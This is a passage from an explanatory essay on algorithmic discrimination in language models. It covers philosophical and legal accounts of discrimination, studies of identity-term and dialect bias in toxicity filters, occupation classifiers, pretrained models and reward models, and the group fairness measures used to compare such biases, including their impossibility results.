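On a *harm* account, discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off. Its defenders can reply that losing that particular job was a harm, or that the employer showed bad character without doing anything impermissible. On a *disrespect* account, the employer wronged the woman by giving her interests less weight because of her sex. On an *expressive* account, firing a woman for her sex sends a demeaning message, given the history of women's employment, whatever the employer privately thinks. Critics of this view compare the employer to a tourist who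 utters a slur without knowing what it means. If the slur hurts nobody and the tourist is not at fault for his ignorance, it is unclear what was wrong with saying it.

The harm account is the easiest to apply to a language model because it doesn't require the model to have a mind. The disrespect account has to be applied to the people responsible for the model. A company that knows its filter deletes harmless comments about being gay, and could fix it cheaply but doesn't, gives the affected users' interests too little weight. Sophia Moreau describes indirect discrimination as this sort of negligence. The expressive account applies to a filter that publicly labels "I am a gay man" as toxic, since readers can reasonably take offence at the label even though no one intended any.

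Moreau also argues that discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in several ways. It can keep a group subordinate, deny its members basic goods, or force them to plan their lives around a trait. The last happens to dialect speakers who rewrite every post to get it past a filter. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, likewise doubts that any single account will succeed. He finds that accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations each explain some standard cases but do less well with algorithmic discrimination.

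When testing models, it makes sense to keep the condition that reliance on the cue must harm someone, because a tester can look for deleted comments and lost job offers but won't find contempt in a classifier's parameters. A company may still have done something wrong before anyone finds such a harm, especially if it never looked.

### When a model should treat groups differently

Many fairness tests change the group mentioned in a prompt and count any change in the answer as bias. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, object that some questions have different right answers for different groups. The draft in the United States applies only to men, and a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks the researchers reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating groups alike.

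Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer singles out one of two groups. In the other half, the right answer is that the groups do not differ. They score models with two measures:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} \qquad\qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

On questions where the groups differ, $A$ is the number of answers with the right group, $B$ the number with the wrong group, and $C$ the number with no difference between the groups. On the remaining questions, $D$ is the number of answers that wrongly single out the first group, and $E$ the number that wrongly single out the second. A model that always singled out a group, and picked the right one whenever there was one, would score 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

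Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models scored better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Instructions to avoid bias lowered DiffAware scores in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

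That is a factual error, and half of the question sets test for errors of this kind. The other half depend on values. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, and the answer key has yes as the correct answer. Someone who opposes affirmative action will reject that answer, and a low score on that set would then reflect disagreement rather than incompetence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the sets that fit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

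A low score may also reflect a habit of treating everyone the same. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether group membership should matter before answering. On the four value-based sets, this gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. They infer that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. However, giving a model the correct first-step decision sometimes failed to improve its final answer or made it worse, which complicates this explanation.

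These scores also depend heavily on wording. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), Gemma 2 9B's DiffAware score on the affirmative-action set ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 combinations of prompts. A single score is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave with a different prompt.

Anyone who builds a fairness test must decide in advance which differences are legitimate. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) make this decision explicit in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the answers should match, should differ or may do either. They describe the labels as contestable normative claims. That description is fair, and it applies equally to the unstated assumption in some tests that every answer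 should match.

### When the correlation is accurate

Accuracy is the most common justification for using a demographic cue. About 58% of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay" that were used to build the toxicity filter were toxic, so the word was good evidence for a higher toxicity score. *Statistical discrimination* means treating people differently based on such evidence about their group. According to the philosopher Annabelle Lever, Lippert-Rasmussen sees nothing obviously wrong with relying on statistics when finer-grained evidence is unavailable or too hard to get. If a particular case is wrong, it must be because of something else about the treatment or the reasons for it.

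A popular answer is that people have a right to be treated as individuals. Beeghly argues in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* that this right cannot explain why stereotyping is wrong, however one interprets it. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, accepts the right but interprets it as a claim to a fair share of the law's burdens and benefits. On this interpretation, statistical prediction is permissible if people can anticipate which variables will count against them and can act to avoid them. Jorgensen is writing about law enforcement, but few language models would meet these conditions, because users don't know which of their words affect the output and can't easily stop writing in their own dialect.

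Fairness sometimes requires us to ignore accurate information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of airport security, where everyone's bags go through the scanner even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. It seems fair for everyone to share the inconvenience equally, and it may not seem fair to single out the riskier passengers.

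Even someone who accepts statistical discrimination in principle can object to the toxicity filter, because the rest of the comment offered finer-grained evidence. Deleting every comment that contains "gay" would also treat a 58% probability as a certainty. The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* similarly argues that a judge who mistook the lawyer Bryan Stevenson for the defendant acted as though he knew something that was at best likely.

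The 58% figure may not hold in other settings either. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* discusses how an accurate generalisation about a group can mislead when people apply it to a new setting. On a support forum for gay teenagers, far fewer than 58% of comments containing "gay" are likely to be abusive, so a filter that still used the 58% estimate there would be inaccurate and unfair.

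The origin of the correlation also matters. Deborah Hellman argues that using a trait against people can *compound* an earlier injustice when the trait carries information only because of that injustice. The word "gay" predicts abuse because people abuse gay people. A filter that uses this correlation to delete harmless comments therefore harms the targets of that abuse again. This objection would apply even if the correlation were perfectly stable.

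### How the law divides these cases

US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, in which someone treats a person worse because of a protected attribute, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. The distinction matters for systems like Amazon's experimental résumé screener, which, according to Bell and Wang, ranked women's applications lower because most of the résumés in its training data came from men. To prove disparate treatment, a plaintiff would normally have to show that Amazon intended to disfavour women. A disparate-impact claim would instead start from the unequal results, and Amazon would then have to show that the screener was related to the job and necessary to the business. Even then, Amazon could lose if it had refused a less discriminatory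 alternative.

*Proxy discrimination* is hard to classify as either direct or indirect discrimination. If every woman in a workforce were under 5′10″ and every man over it, a height rule set at 5′10″ would have the same effect as a rule about sex without mentioning sex. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen, in an article summarised in Aarhus University's *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, argue that prominent cases of algorithmic discrimination belong to a third category. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) note in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that in Europe, direct discrimination, unlike indirect discrimination, generally has no "objective justification" defence. If a court treated a company's reliance on a proxy as direct discrimination, showing that the proxy was accurate would usually not help the company.

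US courts have no settled rule on how strong a proxy may be. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* considers several possible rules, from a ban on proxies to a cap on their predictive power. The federal government currently emphasises intent. In a July 2025 memorandum, Attorney General Pam Bondi warned recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria acting as proxies are unlawful if someone designs or applies them to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. Its examples include "lived experience" and geographic targeting, so the memorandum is aimed largely at diversity programmes.

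Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has shrunk. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give it low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. Neither step repealed the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to federal employment law in 1991, so workers can still bring claims under it themselves. States such as California also apply their own rules.

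The EU's AI Act, by contrast, places duties on developers before anyone complains. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Comment filters are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 10 would not cover the filter that penalises the word "gay" even after the duties take effect.

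## How demographic cues come to drive predictions

The EU's AI Act will require some developers to examine training data for bias, and anyone doing so needs to know how demographic cues enter a model. They can enter through the choice of texts, the labels people attach to them, or real differences between the groups the texts describe. Modern language models can also pick them up from the web text they learn from before training for any specific task, and from people's preferences between answers. The route limits which remedies can work. For example, collecting more comments won't help if annotators misread the dialect the comments are written in.

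### Too few harmless examples

In the Wikipedia comments used to train the toxicity filter, "gay" was six times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall. Dixon and colleagues checked 51 identity terms for the same skew and found that it varied widely. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments and "homosexual" four times, but "black" was only slightly more common, "feminist" was no more common, and "bisexual" was less common. A classifier trained on this data can therefore learn to treat some groups' names, but not others, as signs of toxicity.

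To test whether the shortage of harmless examples was to blame, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most skewed terms. This was enough to lower the proportion of toxic examples among those containing each term to the proportion in the whole data set. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short. They assumed that the Wikipedia passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. For comparison, they trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead.

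All the models then scored 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything". The original model ranked a toxic sentence above a harmless one 95.2% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with the targeted passages and 94.6% for the one trained with the random passages. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The targeted passages' gain of 0.8 percentage points removed about a sixth of the ranking errors. The random passages did not improve the ranking, so the gain did not come from extra data alone.

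This experiment shows that adding harmless examples weakens the shortcut, but it doesn't show how the skew arose. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, list three possible sources: the site's mix of users, the annotators' biases, and the method of selecting comments to label. If abusive users single out gay people, even a random sample of comments will contain the skew.

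Template sentences are also much simpler than what people write online. Borkan and colleagues therefore released CivilComments, a large collection of real comments in which crowd workers had marked references to identity. It became a standard test for this kind of bias. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), the collection holds about two million comments posted on English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, of which 448,000 have labels for both toxicity and identity. Up to ten people judged most of these comments, and the data include the share who found each one toxic. Researchers usually have to choose a cut-off to turn that share into a yes-or-no label. Under majority rule, a comment that four in ten annotators found toxic counts as harmless, and flagging it counts as an error.

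The models in these early experiments were small networks that learned mostly from the labelled comments, but larger pretrained models have the same problem. BERT and RoBERTa both relied on identity terms when Ravuru and Srivastava tested them on CivilComments, and in 2025 Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial moderation services did too.

### Labels that penalise a dialect

Adding harmless comments to the training data helps only if annotators recognise them as harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) argues that annotators often don't when the writer uses African American English. Perspective API, which learned from such annotations, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

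Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. Twitter doesn't record users' race, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets matched to census data by location. The estimated probability of African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. In the smaller collection, its correlation with the more serious label "hate speech" was slightly negative. Annotators apparently read the dialect as rude more than hateful.

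Classifiers trained on these labels learned the pattern. In the smaller collection, the classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. This is possible only if annotators had labelled nearly nine in ten of the African American English tweets offensive, leaving few inoffensive tweets to misclassify. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier favoured Black users.

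These correlations could also come from how the tweets were collected, not only from biased annotators. The smaller collection was built by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, which also picks up slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed. To test the labelling itself, Sap and colleagues asked separate groups of crowd workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. One group saw only the tweet, another also learned its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the likely race of its author. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of answers were "yes" in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third.

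Since the tweets were the same, the difference must come from what the workers knew or were thinking about. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a labelling problem than the correlations are, though it doesn't show which answers were right. Some workers may have softened their judgments to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of all the workers were white. The wider argument also depends on the assumption that tweets are, on average, equally toxic across dialects. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms around profanity.

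A labelling error is harder to detect than a shortage of examples because the test data usually contain the same error. If annotators wrongly label a harmless tweet as offensive and the classifier does too, its answer counts as correct. The 46.3% figure covers only tweets that the annotators considered inoffensive, so it may well understate how often the classifier labelled harmless tweets as offensive.

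Other data sets have the same problem. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them. Later researchers tried to correct the models instead of the labels, but standard debiasing techniques did not close the gap, according to the review in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026).

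Current chat models can judge toxicity from an instruction, without a set of labelled tweets, but they still penalise African American English. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on pairs of messages with the same content, one of them in African American English. Eighteen of the models called the African American English version toxic more often, by nine percentage points on average. The bias must therefore have sources besides the labels for a particular task.

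### Imbalances that exist in the world

Even a representative sample with correct labels can teach a model to use sex as a cue. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which states the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. Recruitment software performs a similar task when it searches online profiles for suitable candidates.

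Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest classifier, which uses only which words occur in a biography, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. This gap arose even though the women were labelled correctly, because using sex makes predictions more accurate on average when the rest of the text is ambiguous.

Suppose a biography fits a surgeon and a physician equally well, the two occupations are equally common, and women are 15% of surgeons and 50% of physicians. If the biography contains "she", the probability that its subject is a surgeon is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.50), or 23%. If it contains "he", the probability is 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.50), or 63%. A classifier that picks the likelier occupation will therefore label all women with ambiguous biographies as physicians and all men with ambiguous biographies as surgeons. It will be right more often than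 a classifier that ignores pronouns, but it will misclassify every female surgeon in this group.

If a recruiter then contacts only the surgeons the classifier recognises, women's share falls further:

$$P(\text{woman} \mid \text{recognised surgeon}) = \frac{0.146 \times 0.545}{0.146 \times 0.545 + 0.854 \times 0.71} \approx 0.116$$

The recruiter starts with a pool that is 14.6% women and ends with one that is 11.6% women. Similar gaps appeared across the occupations. The larger the share of women in an occupation, the better the classifiers recognised its women compared with its men. The correlations were between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three kinds of classifier tested. When De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated repeated rounds, using each round's recognised candidates as the next round's pool, the minority's share kept shrinking.

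Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" narrowed the gaps while barely reducing accuracy, but the correlations only fell to between 0.71 and 0.74. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, a classifier could still guess the subject's sex from the stripped biographies 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The most informative words included "women", "husband" and "mother", and the occupation classifier gave these words more weight once the pronouns were gone. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the problem to blind orchestra auditions, where a curtain hides the musicians but the sound of their shoes can still reveal their sex.

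Some of the remaining gap may not come from classifiers using sex as a cue. Female surgeons may work in different specialties from male surgeons, and a classifier could have trouble with those specialties regardless of the surgeon's sex. Swapping the gendered words in the original biographies changed some predictions, which shows that the classifiers used those words, but this doesn't explain the gaps that remained after the words were removed.

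Newer models don't always reproduce the imbalances of the job market. Törnberg also put different first names into 211 short biographies and asked the 19 models whether the person was hireable. Every model favoured Black names over white ones, by 3 percentage points on average, and Arab names by nearly 8, although real employers call back applicants with minority names less often. Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected for a well-known, easily tested form of bias. Less familiar stereotypes remained. For example, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average.

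### Associations from pretraining

The biography study suggests that a classifier can also come to rely on a demographic cue through text outside its own training set. One classifier was trained on biographies with the pronouns removed, yet it gave "she" a great deal of weight when the word appeared in a test biography. This happened because the classifier represented words with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that other researchers had computed from web text, and these already placed "she" close to words such as "woman". Today's language models apply far more of this kind of prior knowledge to every task.

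Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, looked for such associations by adapting a method from sociolinguistics. In a *matched guise* experiment, people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' characters. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English together with translations into Standard American English, so that "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They inserted each tweet $t$ into a prompt $v$, such as "a person who says $t$ tends to be", and recorded

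$$P(x \mid v(t);\, \theta)$$

the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ continues with the word $x$, for example "lazy" or "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race. Because the two tweets in a pair mean the same thing, a consistent difference between their probabilities must come from the dialect. The researchers also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since real job applicants differ in what they write about as well as how they write.

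The researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the five that Americans most often chose for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. The models' answers were much more favourable when the prompts explicitly mentioned African Americans. The leading associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive for the named group but all negative for the dialect.

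The dialect also affected the models' decisions. The models tended to match its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard instead of professor or economist, although the strength of the association explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige. In imaginary trials where a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence, the models preferred conviction for 68.7% of the African American English texts and 62.1% of the Standard American English ones. For defendants already found guilty of first-degree murder, they preferred the death penalty to a life sentence in 27.7% of the African American English cases and 22.8% of the Standard American English ones. These percentages can't predict real sentences, because no court decides cases this way, but they show that the association can change a model's choice as well as its description of a person.

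Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard dialects or errors did not account for the results. Each grammatical feature of African American English they tested, such as the habitual "be" or leaving out "is", evoked the stereotypes on its own, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

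They attribute the prejudice to pretraining, because the web contains plenty of hostile material about the dialect, including parodies of its speakers. There is some evidence for this. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 had no training on human feedback, so they can't have learned the association from it. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained on human feedback, also supports this explanation. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the stereotypes about African Americans by name rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of the stereotypes about the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a statistically significant change. Human feedback widened the gap by improving only what the model associated with the group's name. But nobody in this study retrained a model on different web text, so although pretraining is the most plausible source, this hasn't been proven.

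More recent tests still show the prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, rated 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions worse, and the difference grew when they saw both versions at once. This is worrying because an employer who uses a model to rank applicants is asking for this sort of comparison.

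Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, and they present this as contrary to the earlier results. However, the two experiments tested different things. Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans without showing the model any text in the dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues showed it the text and added a label. A model could easily have learned to describe a racial group favorably while still giving a lower rating to a tweet labelled as non-standard.

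Törnberg's dialect experiment, run between January and March 2026, tested the newest models of the three studies. All 19 models were less likely to call a text professional in tone if it was in African American English, by 77 percentage points on average, and less likely to call its author hireable, by 31 points. The first result partly reflects convention, since many people use "professional" to mean roughly "in standard English". If a model follows that usage, its ratings reflect other people's prejudice as much as its own. The hireability result is harder to excuse, especially as the same models favoured applicants with Black names. A test that used only names would have missed the penalty. The experiment used just 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg constructed by applying known features of the dialect, so the exact sizes of the gaps may not hold for texts people actually write.

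### Preferences between answers

Reward models learn from people's choices between answers, so they can acquire biases of their own. Mire and colleagues tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and then used fixed rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. All 17 picked the better answer less often after translation, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

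Part of the explanation is probably that the preference data contain very little African American English. If so, the problem resembles the shortage of harmless comments about gay people, but at a later stage of training. The reward models also gave lower scores to the translated answers themselves, but this result is less certain because speakers of the dialect rated one of the two translation methods only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Unnatural wording, rather than dialect, may have lowered the scores. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six of the models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no clear difference.

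When prompts were in African American English, all 17 models also preferred answers in mainstream English. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues mention a study in which speakers of the dialect had less trust in a chatbot that used it than in one that used standard English.

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) studied stated identities instead of dialect. They gave a reward model two copies of the same answer, one beginning with "I am a woman." and the other beginning with "I am a man." or left unchanged. An unbiased model should prefer each copy half the time. A model trained on votes from Reddit's legal advice forum preferred the "I am a woman." copy to the unchanged one in 98.8% of cases and to the "I am a man." copy in 90.5%.

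These percentages make the bias look larger than it is, because when two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for one identity decides the comparison every time. A more informative test attaches the statements to answers of different quality. When the better answer began with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman.", the model's accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points from its usual 79%. The stated identity sometimes outweighed the quality of the answer, but usually didn't. On a forum about human resources, the same setup reduced a model's accuracy to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

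The preference data are the most likely source of the bias in this experiment, because models that started with different preferences became alike after training on the same data, and training on other data produced other preferences. Before preference training, one underlying language model strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", for example, and another did the opposite. After training on the Reddit votes, all the models preferred women to men and, less consistently, Black people to Hispanic and white people. Models trained on Anthropic's preference data, in which machines wrote the answers, favoured answers with no statement of identity and tended to rank "I am white." above "I am black."

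The implications for chatbot users are less clear. Kumar and colleagues put the statement in the *answer*, where it describes the author, but a chatbot rarely has reason to say it is a woman. Demir and colleagues put the demographic information in the prompt instead. The reward model they used, Skywork, scored the same response higher when the prompt concerned a white or male person, the reverse of the preference that models learned from Reddit.

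Even that difference may do no harm by itself. A reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant $c(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ changes nothing:

$$\big[r(x,a) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,b) + c(x)\big] = r(x,a) - r(x,b)$$

The reinforcement learning method that Demir and colleagues use also cancels the constant, because it compares answers only within a prompt. Demographic information becomes dangerous when it changes which answer scores highest. If a reward model scores a warm tone higher for women and a direct list of steps higher for men, the chat model will learn to answer them differently. Skywork's bonus for white and male prompts was larger for responses that a model had written for those same prompts, which suggests the effect was not just a harmless constant. Demir and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning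 widened the differences in response quality between groups.

### An error gap without a known cause

A higher error rate for one group does not by itself show that a model uses group membership as a cue, though researchers often draw that conclusion. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show why a further test is needed. They asked language models to read the social history in hospital patients' notes and classify each patient's drug use as current, past or none known. Their main measure was the false-positive rate, the share of patients with no recorded drug use whom the model labelled as current or past users. Such an error could stigmatise a patient and affect later care.

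Without any examples to learn from, Llama 3.1 70B had a false-positive rate of 66% on notes that recorded alcohol use and 29% on the rest. Sakib and colleagues deleted the mention of alcohol to test whether it was responsible. The rate on the first group fell to 55%, so the model did rely on the mention to some extent. But the rate on the other notes also fell slightly, to 25%, so the gap narrowed only from 37 percentage points to 30. Most of the difference between the two groups must therefore have come from something other than the mention.

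The results also differed by sex. Among patients whose notes recorded alcohol use, the model wrongly attributed drug use to 71% of the men and 54% of the women. Sakib and colleagues say that the models "appear to leverage patient gender". They did not test this by changing only the patient's sex in a note, so the gap has several possible explanations.

For instance, suppose a model ignores sex and wrongly reports drug use in 80% of notes that mention smoking and 40% of those that don't. If 80% of the men's notes and 35% of the women's mention smoking, the false-positive rates will be 72% for men and 54% for women, which is almost exactly the gap in the study. Clinicians may also describe men's and women's habits in different words, or record them in more detail for one sex.

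Other results from the study make a simple bias against men a less likely explanation. On notes that did not record alcohol use, Llama's error rates were almost equal, at 28% for men and 29% for women. On notes that did record it, another model, Qwen-72B, made more errors about women than about men (68% against 61%). The samples also seem small. The percentages are consistent with 104 men and 41 women, which would give Llama's gap on the notes recording alcohol use a 95% confidence interval of about zero to 35 percentage points.

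Men whom a model wrongly records as drug users have grounds for complaint whatever the cause, so the gap is still worth fixing. But deleting every reference to sex would do little good if the model is relying on references to smoking. Equal error rates also don't show that a model doesn't use sex as a cue. In the biography study, classifiers gave weight to the word "women" even for occupations in which they correctly identified men and women at about the same rate.

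## Measures that compare groups

The hospital study found a gap between men and women in false-positive rates, one of many quantities that researchers compare. Czarnowska and colleagues collected 22 measures of bias in language systems. Six compare a model's results on edited versions of the same text, and the other 16 compare its results on different sets of texts, such as comments that mention women and comments that mention men. Measures that compare groups can disagree about which of two models is fairer.

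Suppose a filter, model A, checks 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 name an identity group and 9,000 do not.

| Comments | Number | Flagged as toxic | Model A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the group, toxic | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Name the group, harmless | 600 | 240 | 60% |
| Other, toxic | 900 | 720 | 80% |
| Other, harmless | 8,100 | 405 | 95% |

Model A gets 9,155 comments right, so its average accuracy is 91.6%, but it wrongly flags 240 of the 600 harmless comments that name the group. In the formulas below, $Y=1$ means a comment is toxic, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the filter flags it, and $Z=1$ means it names the group.

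### Demographic parity and equalized odds

*Demographic parity* requires the filter to flag the same share of both sets:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=0)$$

Model A flags 620 of the 1,000 comments that name the group (62%) and 1,125 of the other 9,000 (12.5%), a gap of 49.5 percentage points. But even a perfect filter would have a gap of 30 points, because 40% of the comments that name the group are toxic, compared with 10% of the others. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject demographic parity partly for this reason. In CivilComments, a real dataset, 28% of the comments that mention gay people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

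A filter can also achieve parity in a useless way. Anthis and Veitch (2023) point out in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that picking members of a group arbitrarily until the rates match is enough. If model A kept a random 125 of its 620 flags on comments that name the group, it would flag 12.5% of both sets but catch only about 77 of the 400 toxic comments. Many of those comments presumably attack the group, so its members would lose most of their protection from abuse.

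Demographic parity has the advantage of not depending on the labels, so a difference in flag rates will still show up when annotators have mistaken a dialect for rudeness. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers parity appropriate for employment and admissions, where there may be legal or other reasons to want equal rates, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

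*Equalized odds*, which Hardt and colleagues propose instead, compares only comments with the same true label:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, Z=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, Z=0), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

For $y=0$ this requires equal false-positive rates, and for $y=1$ equal true-positive rates. Model A's false-positive rates are 40% and 5%, a gap of 35 points, and its true-positive rates are 95% and 80%, a gap of 15 points. A perfect filter has no gap in either rate. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker requirement, *equal opportunity*, which covers only the people who deserve the good outcome. The good outcome for a comment filter is publication, so equal opportunity would compare the false-positive rates.

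Equalized odds detects model A's main fault, but it depends on correct labels and doesn't show what causes a gap. Hardt and colleagues call their measure "oblivious" because it uses only the label, the prediction and the attribute. They prove that two situations with different causes, one intuitively fair and the other not, can produce the same numbers. Testing whether the group's name causes a gap therefore requires changing the name.

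### Predictive parity and the impossibility results

*Predictive parity* starts from the filter's decision and requires flagged comments to be equally likely to be toxic in both sets:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, Z=1) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, Z=0)$$

This probability is the filter's *precision*. Model A's precision is 380/620, or 61%, on comments that name the group and 720/1,125, or 64%, on the rest. A moderator who reviewed only flagged comments would see almost no difference between the two sets, even though harmless comments in one set are eight times as likely to be flagged as those in the other.

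The same disagreement arose over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that its ratings satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that both could be right. If $p$ is the share of a group that is truly positive (its *base rate*), PPV the precision, and TPR and FPR the true- and false-positive rates, then

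$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \cdot \mathrm{TPR}$$

The equation follows from the definitions and holds for any classifier. In the comment example, $p/(1-p)$ is 2/3 for comments that name the group and 1/9 for the others. A filter with equal precision and equal true-positive rates in both sets must therefore have a false-positive rate six times as high for comments that name the group, unless it never flags a harmless comment. In Chouldechova's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so COMPAS could not have both equal precision and equal error rates for the two groups.

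This determines the ratio between the false-positive rates but not their size. A filter with 90% precision and a 95% true-positive rate in both sets would have false-positive rates of 7.0% and 1.2%. The ratio is still six, but the gap is less than 6 percentage points instead of 35. Unequal base rates are therefore a weak justification for model A's false positives, because a more accurate filter would wrongly flag far fewer comments.

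Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for models that output probabilities. One of their conditions is *calibration*: of the comments in each group that receive a score of 0.7, 70% should be toxic. The other two are that toxic comments should have the same average score $u$ in both groups, and that harmless comments should have the same average score $v$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so $p = pu + (1-p)v$, which rearranges to

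$$v = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-u)$$

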